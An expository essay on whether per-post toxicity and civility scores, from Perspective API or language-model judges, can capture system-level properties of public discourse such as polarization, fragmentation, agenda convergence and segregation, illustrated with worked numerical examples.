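# Individual-output scores versus system-level properties of public discourse

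## What is scored and what is meant by healthy public discourse

Public discourse is how members of a society argue about their common affairs, and much of it now happens in written posts, comments and replies online. Platforms and researchers usually judge its condition by using a program to score each message separately for some quality, most often toxicity, and then averaging the scores. Many of the things people mean by healthy public discourse, such as contact between political camps or a shared set of facts, are properties of whole populations, and it is an open question how much of them an average score can capture.

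Suppose the average toxicity score on a political forum falls by half in a year because left-wing and right-wing members, whose quarrels used to produce most of the rude comments, no longer talk to each other. Each camp keeps to its own threads, where there is little to fight about. The scores may all be correct, but whether a member thinks the forum has improved depends on whether they wanted fewer insults or wanted citizens to argue across party lines, which has stopped.

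### From a text to a number

The unit of scoring is an item, which is one post, one comment, or one reply from a language model. An item classifier is a program, trained on examples that people have labelled, that takes the text of an item and returns a number. Conversation AI, the research initiative behind the best-known toxicity model, says the model scores a text by its similarity to comments that people have called toxic. In Google's tutorial *Get started with Perspective API*, the sample comment receives a toxicity score of 0.9 out of 1.0.

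Someone has to choose a threshold before the score can be used to filter comments or count toxic ones. The comment software in The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* rejects anything above 0.8 by default. Two studies use lower thresholds for the same score. *ModelCitizens* (2025), which examines how different communities judge harmful speech, counts a text as toxic from 0.7, and *Optimus* (2025), which examines how to keep chatbots civil during further training, does so from 0.5. A comment that scores 0.6 is therefore toxic by the threshold in *Optimus* but acceptable by the other two.

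The last step combines many scores into one aggregate score, such as a mean, a weighted mean, or the share of scores above a threshold. If nine comments score 0.1 and one scores 0.9, the mean is 0.18, and 10% of the comments score above a threshold of 0.8. An analyst may also weight each score by views. If the comment that scored 0.9 drew 910 of 1,000 views and the others drew ten each, the weighted mean is 0.83. Evaluators of language models also aggregate scores. *SGM* (2025), which tests a method for making image-and-text models less toxic, averages the toxicity scores of the models' answers within each category of test prompt and compares models on the result.

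### Perspective API and what replaces it

Most of these scores came from Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit within Google, launched in 2017 as a free service that other programs could call over the internet. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make someone leave the conversation. This definition covers more than the text, since whether people leave is a fact about the discussion. But the program processes only the words, and its score estimates how readers would take them. Perspective also scores narrower attributes, including insult, threat, profanity and identity attack, and it covers 18 languages.

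Jigsaw (2021) reported that the service was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021. The New York Times used the scores to decide which comments its moderators should see first, and other publishers used them to warn people before they posted. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study the tool. Fifty of them used it to measure online discourse, 61 to score the output of language models, and 29 to filter training data for such models. Another 83 compared it with other detectors, and the remaining 18 were critiques. One company's score thus came to serve as a measure of civility in newspaper comments, social media and chatbots, although Hartmann and colleagues argue that it was never fit for so central a role.

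The service ends on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes this to advances in AI and reduced demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February 2026 and offers no direct help with migration.

Researchers increasingly use language models for scoring, giving the model an instruction and getting back a label or a rating. *ModelCitizens* asks for a yes or no on whether a statement is harmful in its context. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had two Claude models rate news comments from 0 to 100 under Perspective's definition of toxicity. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration on X, used a language model to measure how severe the toxicity was, because Perspective's score only gives how likely a text is to be toxic. A comment that is mildly but unmistakably rude can score higher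 on Perspective than a more serious but veiled threat.

The new judges are probably better on average. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which proprietary language models, from the GPT-4 generation and older, clearly outperformed Perspective at detecting toxic content, though their accuracy was only 70 to 73%. A language model can also consider the comment being replied to, which Perspective's design leaves out. But language models make errors of their own, such as mistaking the word "you" for toxicity, which Yue documents. In all of these studies, the output is still one label or rating for each item.

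### Kinds of polarization

Polarization is the most common complaint about public discourse, and the word has several meanings. Ideological polarization means that groups grow further apart in what they believe or want done. For example, voters in both parties might once have held every view on gun control, but a generation later nearly all of one party want stricter laws and nearly all of the other want looser ones.

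The review *Political polarization and mental wellbeing* (Mahir, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes affective polarization as favouritism toward one's own partisan group and hostility toward the other, often independent of any disagreement about policy. For example, two neighbours might want the same taxes and the same schools but refuse to have each other to dinner because of how they vote.

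Survey researchers usually measure these feelings with the feeling thermometer, a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. The American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of voters in the United States, asks people to rate each party on it. Ratings above 50 are favourable, ratings below 50 are unfavourable, and 50 is neutral. Researchers then subtract the rating of the opposing party from the rating of the respondent's own party, so someone who rates their own party 75 and the other 25 has a gap of 50. *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization* (Tyler and Iyengar, 2023) reports that the average gap grew from 24 degrees in 1980 to 51 in 2020, almost entirely because ratings of the other party fell.

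Part of that growth comes from a change in method. ANES interviewed people face to face until 2012, then mixed in online questionnaires, and in 2020 dropped in-person interviews because of the pandemic. People are franker without an interviewer. Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) puts the difference at roughly 6 to 8 degrees in ratings of the opposing party. But the average rating of the other party also fell in interviews alone, from 48 in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024. Good Authority adds that a low rating doesn't prove hatred, and that people asked about "the Republican Party" may be thinking of its leaders and activists rather than ordinary Republicans.

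The thermometer can also measure people who read a forum every day but never post. They have feelings about the other party and can vote, but a classifier has nothing of theirs to score. Some scholars nonetheless look for polarization in the talk itself. Brüggemann and Meyer (2023), in *When debates break apart*, propose studying how disagreement about issues and disaffection between groups develop in public communication, by examining both its content and the network of interactions.

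Structural polarization is the degree to which that network divides into two camps with few or hostile ties between them. The standard picture is a map of who replies to whom, with two dense clusters and few lines between them. *DSP* (Preti, Riondato and colleagues, 2025) treats structural polarization as a property of social and information networks that analysts can compute without scoring the tone of any post.

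"Few or hostile" combines two conditions that some authors separate. *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026) defines network polarization as mostly friendly relations within groups and mostly unfriendly relations between them. *netseg* (2026), a software package for such measurements, distinguishes polarization, a split into opposed camps, from segregation, the degree of separation between groups. The silent forum is plainly segregated, but it is hard to tell whether its camps are still hostile because nobody writes the replies that would show it.

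The choice of formula can reverse the conclusion about whether a forum is polarized. In the survey *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), polarization requires both a large average distance in belief between connected users and strong ideological clustering. When a forum has split into camps and every remaining tie links two people who agree, clustering is strong but the average distance is zero. The forum therefore does not meet the survey's criteria, and an analyst who used distance alone would report that polarization had vanished.

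### Fragmentation and shared facts

Fragmentation is the division of a public into several groups that attend to different topics or sources and seldom interact. For example, the readers of a city's only newspaper might move to a dozen video channels and group chats, each with its own news. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of mathematical models of how opinions spread, notes that authors disagree on how fragmentation relates to polarization. Some consider a society more polarized the more subgroups it splits into, while others define polarization as a split into exactly two poles, so further splitting reduces it.

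The same review describes the effective number of groups, a measure political scientists first devised for counting parties. It equals 1/Σp², where p is each group's share of the population. Four equal groups give 4, while four groups with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10% give about 1.9 because one group dominates. The measure depends only on the groups' sizes, so it has to be paired with a measure of whether the groups are in contact.

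Shared factual ground is the set of facts that different groups have all encountered and accept. Two parties that blame each other for a rise in unemployment share some if both know that unemployment rose, but they share none on that point if one party's supporters never heard the figure or think the statistics office invented it. Groups that accept the same facts can still disagree for years about what those facts mean. Mahir and colleagues use the term interpretive polarization for cases where opposing groups read different meanings into the same events.

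### What makes a property system-level

The philosopher of science Wimsatt (1997) observes in *Aggregativity* that most scientists call a property of a system emergent when it depends on how the parts are organized. "System-level" has a similar but narrower meaning here. A property of a population or network is system-level if two populations can have identical lists of item scores but differ in that property because of how people, items and ties are arranged.

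The same individual scores can occur in populations with different patterns of interaction. Suppose Ann and Bob are on the left, Carl and Dora are on the right, and each writes one reply, with toxicity scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 respectively. In one population, Ann and Bob reply to each other, as do Carl and Dora. In another, Ann and Carl reply to each other, as do Bob and Dora. The scores are the same in both, but the share of replies that cross the political divide is zero in the first and 100% in the second. No calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish the two populations, because its input is identical for both. A more accurate classifier would make the scores more reliable but would not show who replied to whom. Weighting by views would not help either if all four replies had the same number of views, because view counts don't record who the viewers were.

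Affective polarization also meets the definition. Researchers compute it as an average over people, but the result depends on which party each person belongs to. Suppose two voters from opposite parties each give one party 80 degrees and the other 20. If both favour their own party, the mean gap between own-party and rival-party ratings is 60. If one prefers the rival party, the gaps are 60 and −60, so the mean is zero even though the four ratings are the same. Similarly, very different networks can have similar spreads of opinion. For this reason, *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (2026), a simulation study of friend recommendations, measures polarization by the spread of opinions and counts the network's disconnected parts separately.

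Item scores may still predict a property of the system even when they cannot determine it. If forums with falling toxicity nearly always turned out to have more contact between camps, a fall in average toxicity would be a useful sign of that contact, and the silent forum would be a rare exception.

There are three main views on what to measure. The first is to score individual items, because posts and replies are what moderators, ranking systems and model developers can act on. The second is to measure the system directly, with surveys and network data. The third is to keep item scores but give higher scores to posts that people on different sides of a divide approve of, a practice known as bridging. The disagreement is partly about evidence: how closely item scores track the state of the whole system, whether network measures are reliable enough to guide decisions, and whether having many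 posts that both sides approve of means that the sides get along. People also disagree about aims, such as whether a forum with fewer insults but no argument across party lines is a success.

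## The case for scoring individual posts and replies

People who favour item scores first argue that those who run feeds, moderate comments or train language models act on one post or reply at a time and cannot adjust polarization directly. To reduce it, they need a number that a program can compute for each post or reply before they decide what to do with it.

### Why the single item is a practical unit

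Scoring individual comments began as a way to save labour. Sorting millions of comments by hand was so expensive that many news sites closed their comment sections, according to Google's *When computers learn to swear*, which announced Perspective. The New York Times later used Perspective to triple the number of articles open to comments, as Google's *New York Times: Using AI to host better conversations* reports. Conversation AI also built Tune, a browser extension that lets readers choose which comments to see by their toxicity scores. These uses require a score for each comment, which a yearly survey of how readers feel about each other cannot provide.

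Scoring is also fast enough to do while a user waits for a feed to load. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues gave volunteers a browser extension that sent their X feed to a server, which scored and reordered the posts. This added about three seconds when the feed first opened.

A scorer of individual items is easy to audit because anyone who doubts a score can read the item and judge for themselves. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, had language models reorder YouTube's recommendations and checked the labels they used against human ones. Their prompt for conspiratorial or extreme videos caught 88% of the videos that people had put in that category, but only 62% of the videos it flagged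 belonged there. The two main human annotators agreed only moderately with each other (0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A platform can run these checks before it uses the scorer in a feed.

Each post or reply also comes from a particular person or model, so it is clear where to intervene. A site can warn someone who is about to post an insult, and a developer can find a chatbot reply that went wrong and train the model to avoid similar ones. These corrections don't work for a ten-year rise in polarization, which has no single author.

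### Societal objective functions

Toxicity is a narrow target, and some supporters of item scores want feeds to serve democracy more broadly. Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), a commentary by the computer scientist Michael Bernstein and colleagues, argues that no feed is neutral. Platforms already rank posts by a weighted combination of signals, most of which concern what the individual user enjoys. A score for a societal value could be added to these signals.

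For example, suppose one post has a predicted engagement of 10 and an antidemocratic score of 20, and another has 7 and 8. If the platform subtracts half the antidemocratic score from the engagement, the totals are 0 and 3, so the second post ranks first. If it subtracts only a tenth, the totals are 8 and 6.2, so the first post ranks first. Bernstein and colleagues want choices like this weight to be explicit so that people can argue about them.

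Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, worked out how to produce such a score. An objective function is the quantity that an algorithm tries to make as large or as small as possible, and theirs comes from social science. They started with a measure of antidemocratic attitudes from a study by Voelkel and colleagues, which tested 25 interventions on 32,059 people. It has eight categories:

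- partisan animosity, or dislike of the other party's supporters;
- support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election;
- support for partisan violence;
- support for undemocratic candidates, meaning a willingness to vote for one's own party's candidate despite such practices;
- opposition to bipartisanship, or resistance to the parties working together;
- social distrust, or distrust of people in general;
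- social distance, such as discomfort at having close friends in the other party;
- biased evaluation of politicized facts, or doubting facts that favour the other party's view of the world.

Jia and colleagues then adapted the survey of people's attitudes to rate posts. They rated how far a post would promote each of the eight attitudes in its audience, with 1 for no sign, 2 for some and 3 for a strong presence, giving a total between 8 and 24. Two researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts this way and agreed closely. But the original survey was validated on people's answers about themselves, and judging how a post will affect its readers requires separate evidence, so the team went on to run experiments with readers.

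They then wrote the definitions and rating rules into prompts for GPT-4, refined the prompts on 205 of the posts and tested them on the other 200. The model's totals put the posts in much the same order as the human totals, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Agreement was much weaker on support for undemocratic practices and support for undemocratic candidates. Human raters gave 99% of the test posts the lowest rating on these, so the model had few positive cases to identify.

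The scoring rules have some odd consequences. The partisan violence prompt, which Stanford HAI prints in full, scores posts on support for violence, partisan name-calling, and emotion or exaggeration. A post with none of these gets a 1, a post with name-calling or emotion but no support for violence gets a 2, and a post with all three gets a 3. A calmly worded post in favour of violence fits none of these rules, while a post with name-calling that never mentions violence gets a 2. Name-calling also counts toward partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, so one insult can raise the total through three categories.

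The last step is to rerank the feed. In the simplest version, posts with high totals go to the bottom. Other versions cover them with a warning or replace them with posts that score better. Downranking lowered readers' animosity compared with a feed ranked by engagement, although a chronological feed did about as well. Piccardi and colleagues adapted the method for live feeds. In their version, a language model picks out the political posts, counts how many of the eight categories each one expresses, and marks a post for reranking if the count is four or more.

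### Scores for good qualities

A feed with fewer hostile posts may still contain little that helps people understand each other. In a 2024 article excerpted by The Living Library, Yasmin Green, the head of Jigsaw, said that the internet was driving people further apart. Jigsaw had just released classifiers for qualities a platform might want more of. The excerpt on beSpacific lists personal story, curiosity, nuance, compassion, reasoning, affinity and respect. It adds that language models made such classifiers affordable, since even detecting simple kinds of toxicity used to require millions of labelled examples.

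These are known as bridging attributes because Jigsaw expects comments with them to help people talk across a divide. The classifier needs only the text, not information about who wrote or liked it. If someone opposes a new cycle lane, the reply "Which part of the route worries you?" should score higher on curiosity than "You clearly never leave your car". Other bridging methods use the votes of people on each side.

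Experiments can test whether such wording brings people together, and the results may vary with the attribute and the topic. In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity*, a 2024 experiment, readers of a politics article found the comments more respectful and trustworthy when constructive or curious ones came first, but not when personal stories did. Kyrychenko (2025) applied the same attributes to a language model's replies to examine which qualities predict the ratings people give.

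### From scored replies to claims about a debate

Researchers also use scores of individual posts to describe how a whole debate develops. In *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, Lasser, Herderich and colleagues (2023) studied 1.15 million German tweets from 2015 to 2018, in about 130,000 discussions that began with posts by news organisations, journalists, bloggers and politicians. One classifier estimated the probability that each tweet contained hate speech. Other classifiers identified how the writer argued, which groups the tweet mentioned and what emotions it expressed.

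The team then compared tweets with what followed them at three scales: the direct reply, the rest of the discussion, and the following days. Simple opinions without insults preceded the least hate, even when no facts supported them. Emotional tweets, including those expressing enthusiasm or pride, tended to precede more hate. Hate, toxicity and extremity all rose sharply during the migrant crisis of 2015 and again after the election of 2017. Because the measures came from independently developed classifiers, a fault in any one of them is unlikely to explain the shared pattern.

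The results on what preceded hate are harder to interpret because Lasser and colleagues could not assign people to write angry or calm tweets. They matched similar cases to get closer to cause and effect, but a shocking news story might still produce both emotional tweets and later hate. The daily figures also describe only the tweets posted that day, not the feelings of everyone who read them.

Scoring a reply together with the post it answers can reveal more than scoring either text alone. In *Measuring Social Media Polarization Using Large Language Models and Heuristic Rules*, Chowdhury, Rashid and Terejanu (2026) used a language model to label each tweet's stance on climate change or gun control, whether it expressed strong negative emotion toward people with opposing views, and whether the reply agreed with the tweet above it. They then used fixed rules to convert the labels into a polarization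 score from 0 to 10.

| Stances of the two tweets | Hostile emotion in either | Reply agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | No | Yes | 0 |
| Same | No | No | 2 |
| Opposite | No | No | 4 |
| Same | No | Yes | 6 |
| Opposite | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Opposite | Yes | No | 8 |
| Same | Yes | No | 8 |
| Same | Yes | Yes | 10 |

In their example, one person tweets that climate change is real and urgent, and another replies that it is a hoax and calls the first a fool. The stances are opposite, the reply is hostile and the two disagree, so the pair scores 8. A conversation's score is the mean of its pairs' scores. Chowdhury and colleagues found that conversations with a mean above 7 were most common before scheduled events, such as a United Nations environment meeting, but were most common during and after sudden events, such as a hurricane or a mass shooting.

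This method can partly detect the problem with the forum whose two camps stopped talking to each other. Heated quarrels between the camps would have scored 8. The calm agreement that replaced them scores 6, which is still worse than the 4 for polite disagreement between the camps. The pair score can detect this because it uses some information about who replies to whom.

The rules reflect their designers' judgement of what polarization looks like, and Chowdhury and colleagues leave validation in other political settings to future work. The prompt defines agreement as having similar views on the topic, so two tweets can hardly agree if their stances are opposite, or disagree if their stances are the same. If the model applies this definition strictly, nearly every pair will score 4, 6, 8 or 10, and almost none will get the 0 meant for constructive exchanges.

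### When item scores would be enough

There is a simple model in which item scores, together with view counts, would be enough to calculate a population's average attitude. Suppose each person's dislike of the other party equals a constant, a, plus b times the sum of the scores of the items that person has seen. To get the average, add up everyone's dislike and divide by the number of people, N. Each item's score, s, enters the sum once for every view, so it can be multiplied by the item's number of views, v:

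average dislike = a + b × Σ(v × s) / N

Suppose there are 100 people, a is 50 degrees and b is 2. A post that scores 5 gets 60 views and a post that scores 1 gets 90. The exposure-weighted total is 5 × 60 + 1 × 90 = 390, so the average dislike is 50 + 2 × 390/100 = 57.8 degrees. If a new ranking cuts the first post to 20 views, the total falls to 190 and the average to 53.8 degrees. Anyone who knew a and b could calculate this without a survey. The calculation also works if people start from different levels of dislike, with a as the average starting level.

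The total score matters here, rather than the view-weighted mean. If everyone spends twice as long scrolling through the same mix of posts, the total doubles but the mean stays the same.

The model holds under three conditions: effects add up, people respond alike, and nobody affects anyone else.

If the effects of posts add up, the fiftieth hostile post does as much harm as the first, and a good rebuttal doesn't weaken the post it answers. Piccardi and colleagues reduced one group's exposure to antidemocratic posts by 91% and raised another's by 23%. Feelings toward the other party shifted by a little over two degrees in both groups, in opposite directions. If the effects strictly added up, the reduction would have had about four times the effect of the increase. The margins of error are too wide to exclude that ratio, and the added posts were chosen to match the participants' own politics,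 so the comparison is only a hint that the effects might not add up.

The evidence on whether people respond alike is mixed. Jia and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that their reranked feeds mainly affected weak partisans, while Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups they had planned to compare, including the two parties. With chatbots, Kyrychenko observed that users who write toxic prompts are more likely to rate toxic replies highly. If responses do differ, sixty views by people a post angers will change the average more than sixty views by people it doesn't bother.

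The condition that nobody affects anyone else is the least realistic one for a medium made of conversation. Someone who reads a hateful post may write another, or may complain about the other party at dinner to a brother who never goes online. An analyst can add the new post to the total later, using its own score and views, but a forecast based on today's posts will not have included it. The total will never include the dinner conversation.

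Even if all three conditions hold, the total doesn't determine how far apart people are. Take two people with the same constants as before, a = 50 and b = 2, and a combined exposure of 20 points. If each sees 10 points' worth of hostile posts, both end up at 70 degrees of dislike. If one sees all 20 and the other sees none, they end up at 90 and 50. The average is 70 in both cases, but in the second they are 40 degrees apart.

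## The case for measuring networks and populations

Adding up item scores can estimate how much hostile material a population has seen, but not how the population has divided. Supporters of system-level measurement conclude that anyone who cares how far apart people are, whether they talk to each other, or whether they know the same facts should measure those things directly. Possible methods include surveys, records of who replies to whom, and comparisons of what different groups discuss.

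### Cortico's four indicators

In March 2018 Roy, Yi and Stevens (2018), in *Measuring The Health of Our Public Conversations*, announced a plan to track the health of public debate in the United States. They wrote for Cortico, a non-profit that drew on MIT Media Lab research into rumours and political tribalism during the 2016 election. They intended to cover talk radio and television as well as social media, and they proposed four indicators:

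- shared attention, or whether people are talking about the same things;
- shared reality, or whether they use the same facts;
- variety, or whether they meet different opinions that rest on those shared facts;
- receptivity, or whether they are open, civil and listening to different opinions.

Much of receptivity can be visible in a single post. Its wording shows whether it is civil, and a classifier for curiosity or respect is meant to detect openness. Listening is harder to see in one text, because a reply like "You're right about the buses" counts as listening only if the other person said something about buses.

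The other indicators draw on each post's topic and any fact or opinion it states, but they measure overlap and variety, which are relations among many posts and many people. Suppose a forum has 100 posts about housing and 100 about crime. If its left-wing and right-wing members each wrote 50 posts on each topic, the two camps divide their attention identically. If the left wrote all the housing posts and the right wrote all the crime posts, their attention doesn't overlap. The posts, topic labels and toxicity scores are the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, an analyst needs to know which camp wrote each post. Measuring variety also requires knowing who saw each post.

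This plan would still need item classifiers to label 200 posts as being about housing or crime. A classifier that confuses the two topics would distort estimates of shared attention, just as a bad toxicity model distorts estimates of average toxicity.

### What became of the projects

Vanian (2018) reported in *Twitter CEO Jack Dorsey Wants the Public's Help In Measuring Twitter's 'Health'* that on the day Cortico published its plan, Jack Dorsey, then the head of Twitter, asked the public to help measure the health of conversation on the service. In posts reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *For Twitter's CEO, a Series of Excuses and Request for Help* (2018), he said he liked the idea because it concerned "a holistic system rather than just the problematic parts", and he compared the indicators to body temperature. He admitted that Twitter didn't know whether Cortico's four indicators were the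 right ones.

Twitter then invited outside researchers to propose metrics and promised the winners funding and access to public data. It received more than 230 proposals and chose two teams.

The University of Oxford team studied prejudice between groups. Earlier research, including work on post-conflict Northern Ireland, had linked positive sentiment, cooperative emotion and complex reasoning in communication between groups to lower prejudice, so the team planned to adapt classifiers for these qualities. Half of Twitter's project to measure a whole system therefore relied on scoring texts, although the researchers also wanted to know whether the effects of friendly contact online carried over offline.

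Rebekah Tromble, a political scientist then at Leiden University, led the other team. MilaNLP's *Twitter Healthy Conversations*, a project page from one of the participating research groups, defines the four metrics her team proposed. Mutual recognition is how much people on opposing sides acknowledge and engage with each other's claims. Diversity of perspectives covers the range of claims on the platform and how likely users are to come across unfamiliar ones. Incivility covers profanity and vulgarity, while intolerance covers attacks on people or groups, particularly over characteristics such as race, gender or religion. A forum whose opposing camps had stopped talking to each other would score well on incivility despite having no mutual recognition.

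In *Twitter hires social scientists to help figure out our conversation problem* (Wood, 2019), Tromble said the metrics would describe a larger conversation on a topic. Twitter could use them to decide where to look more closely, but not to pick out individual tweets to remove. She also warned that more diversity isn't always an improvement, because some people who engage with a wider range of views become more attached to their own. This may draw them into politics, but it may also increase polarization.

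Neither team had data from Twitter by the end of 2019. Columbia Journalism Review's *Silicon Valley's Stonewalling* (2019) reports that the Oxford team had quit by March because it could not agree with Twitter on how to receive the data, and that the Leiden team was still waiting in December. Bocconi University's *Devising Metrics for Assessing Echo Chambers, Incivility, and Intolerance on Twitter* dates the surviving grant to 2019–2021 and describes the planned metrics, but gives no findings.

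Cortico didn't build its indicators either. In a note added in May 2023, Roy and colleagues explain that the organisation never worked on them because it had decided to develop alternatives to social media. By then, outsiders who might have built them had lost an important source of data. According to ISD, which studies extremism and disinformation, Twitter announced in February 2023 that it would end free access to its programming interface, and researchers warned in an open letter that this would endanger more than 250 projects.

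Twitter's definition of healthy content applied to single items. The newsletter article *How User Experience Metrics complement "Content that Requires Enforcement"* lists things users complained about, such as constant arguing and tweets that demean others. Most of this content probably broke no rule that would require Twitter to act, so it would probably have counted as healthy.

Both projects stalled before anyone could test the indicators, so their history is little evidence of whether the indicators would have worked. It does show a practical advantage of item scores. Anyone with a text can score it, but only the platform has data on who saw it, and the platform may not share that data.

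### Why a rude post can help and a polite one can harm

Even with complete data, researchers need a reason to judge the whole debate rather than the contributions to it. Deliberative democrats, who hold that political decisions should rest on an exchange of reasons among equals, offer one. They used to concentrate on single settings, such as a citizens' assembly, and ask whether participants gave reasons and listened. In *A Systemic Approach to Deliberative Democracy* (2012), Jane Mansbridge and colleagues applied the standard to the whole system of parliaments, courts, newspapers, protests and everyday conversations. They asked whether facts and reasons inform the opinions and decisions it produces, whether citizens respect each other, and whether the process includes people on equal terms.

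Suppose people living beside a factory have complained about its fumes for years, but the council has never discussed them. The residents shout down a council meeting and call the councillors cowards. A toxicity classifier would correctly score their words as toxic. But the local paper covers the row, the council orders an air test, and the town now has facts to argue about. Then the factory's owners send a courteous panel of experts to every public session, and the panel talks so long that no resident gets a turn. Nothing the panel says is toxic, but its presence makes the debate worse. Mansbridge and colleagues similarly argue that well-run deliberative forums can do harm if they displace parties or protest movements that were also useful.

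In *Deliberation, Democracy, and the Systemic Turn* (2015), David Owen and Graham Smith object that this way of thinking may excuse too much. If a bad contribution is acceptable whenever it serves the whole, someone can defend almost any bad contribution. A propagandist could claim that his lies provoke useful rebuttals. A society could even count as deliberative when hardly any of its citizens deliberate with each other, as long as its institutions produce the right results. Owen and Smith want to keep the standard that citizens treat one another as equals who owe each other reasons.

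The objection is strongest when nobody measures the debate as a whole. In the factory case, the claim that shouting helped can be checked by finding out whether the council tested the air because of the row or had already booked the test. A platform that leaves abuse online for the sake of vigorous debate, but never examines the debate that follows, has no such defence. And a councillor who received threats against her family would still have a complaint, however much the town later benefited.

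Tromble's team tried to draw this line within the items themselves. She told Wood that, according to her colleague Patricia Rossini's research, swearing and even some name-calling can help people be heard, whereas attacks on people's race or gender break a core democratic norm. On that view, a system-level assessment can excuse rudeness but not intolerance, which is wrong wherever it appears.

### Sensible individuals and a misguided group

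In *The Independence Thesis* (2011), a philosophy of science paper, Conor Mayo-Wilson, Kevin Zollman and David Danks argue that rational individuals can form an irrational group and that irrational individuals can form a rational one. If they are right, advice on how individuals can reason well doesn't tell anyone how to build a community that reasons well.

Mayo-Wilson and colleagues model inquiry as a choice among slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. Each inquirer plays repeatedly, sees their own results and those of their neighbours in a network, and uses a method to choose the next machine. The researchers define several standards of success, based on whether inquirers, alone or in a group, learn in the long run to choose the best machine. They prove that the same method can succeed by a standard for individuals and fail by one for groups, or the reverse.

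Suppose an old treatment is known to cure 50% of patients, and a new one cures 60%, though nobody knows that yet. Doctors try the new treatment on five patients, and only two recover. The chance of a result that poor or worse is about 32%. If ten doctors all hear this result, each has good reason to return to the old treatment. Nobody then gathers more evidence about the new one, and the better treatment disappears. If each doctor had instead treated five patients and heard nothing from the others, the chance of all ten seeing two or fewer recoveries would have been about one in 100,000. One stubborn doctor who kept using the new treatment despite the bad start could also bring the others back to it, because after a thousand patients they would notice that about 600 had recovered.

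In the example, every report is honest and every doctor who follows one is reasonable, so a judge who scored the doctors' messages one at a time would find no fault. The mistake comes from who heard what and when. Political argument is importantly different because citizens often disagree about what they want as well as about what works. But many political disputes have a factual part, such as whether a new policing method reduces crime, and the example applies to that part.

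### How a public agenda fragments

Groups can also fail to argue because they are concerned with different problems. In *Disentangling Public Sphere Fragmentation From Media Choice Expansion*, Lycarião (2024) thinks that echo chambers, where people hear mainly from those who agree with them, do not prove that this has happened, though many writers take them as proof. Partisans may read different newspapers and avoid each other while still fighting over the same issues. In his view, a public sphere works if the public, the media and politicians converge on a common agenda, however little ordinary partisans talk to the other side.

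Lycarião distinguishes three kinds of fragmentation. In one of them, partisan agenda fragmentation, supporters of different parties care about different issues, as when one side talks about the climate and the other about immigration. He considers this a mild threat as long as it is confined to the most politically active people and the wider public still has its main concerns in common. Researchers can detect it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country and comparing the answers by party.

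A second kind is a decline in agenda convergence, in which the agendas of politicians, the media and the public diverge. For example, a government may spend months on a scandal that fills the news while most voters worry about rent. Politicians receive misleading signals about what people want and may respond to the wrong problem or to none. Measuring this requires comparing how much attention each group gives to each issue. Lycarião wants the comparison to include official documents and speeches because politicians' social media posts are a poor guide to their agenda.

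He is most worried about a loss of critical mass, in which too few issues concern enough people to put pressure on anyone in power. He cites political scientist W. Russell Neuman's estimate that an issue reaches critical mass only when at least 10% of the population ranks it among the most important. If 100 people spread their answers evenly over 20 problems, each problem gets 5%, and politicians can safely attend to their own supporters. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would need surveys over many years and data on where people get their news.

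Lycarião prefers surveys to posts for much of this work, following an argument by the agenda researchers Maxwell McCombs, Donald Shaw and David Weaver. Counting posts gives the most weight to the people who write the most, and improving the topic classifier would not correct this. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, five fans write 20 posts each about a new stadium and the other 95 people write one post each about rents. The stadium accounts for 51% of the posts but is the concern of 5% of the people, which is below Neuman's threshold.

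Researchers who all want to measure the system disagree about what it means when a forum's camps stop answering each other. Tromble's team sees such a forum as a set of echo chambers. Lycarião thinks the silence may not matter much if both camps still name the same problems and vote on them. He also cites many studies that found high agenda convergence despite the growth of digital media, so he treats fragmentation as a hypothesis to test in each country.

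### How a population divides when nobody wants it to

Models of how division arises give another reason to look beyond individual items. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), by the economist Thomas Schelling, presents the classic model, in which people who mildly prefer to have some neighbours of their own kind end up living apart. In a small version, eight people from groups A and B stand in a row in the order ABABABAB. Each wants at least one next-door neighbour from their own group and doesn't mind having one from the other. Starting from the left, anyone without a neighbour from their own group moves to the nearest spot that provides one.

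1. The A at the left end has only a B alongside and moves next to the nearest A, which gives BAABABAB.
2. The B who is now at the left end moves next to the nearest B, which gives AABBABAB.
3. The A in fifth place stands between two Bs and moves next to the A on the right, which gives AABBBAAB.
4. The B at the right end moves next to the nearest B, which gives AABBBBAA.

Everyone is now satisfied, so no one moves. At the start no two neighbours belonged to the same group, and now five of the seven neighbouring pairs do. Four of the eight people have no neighbour from the other group, though none of them objected to having one.

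Schelling's better-known version uses a board like a chessboard with some empty squares. A move on this board also affects the people left behind. When an A leaves, another A may have too few A neighbors to be content, and so moves too. Large single-group areas can form even when everyone would accept being in the minority on their own block. Online, the equivalent of moving is leaving a forum or following a different account, and neither produces a post for a classifier to score.

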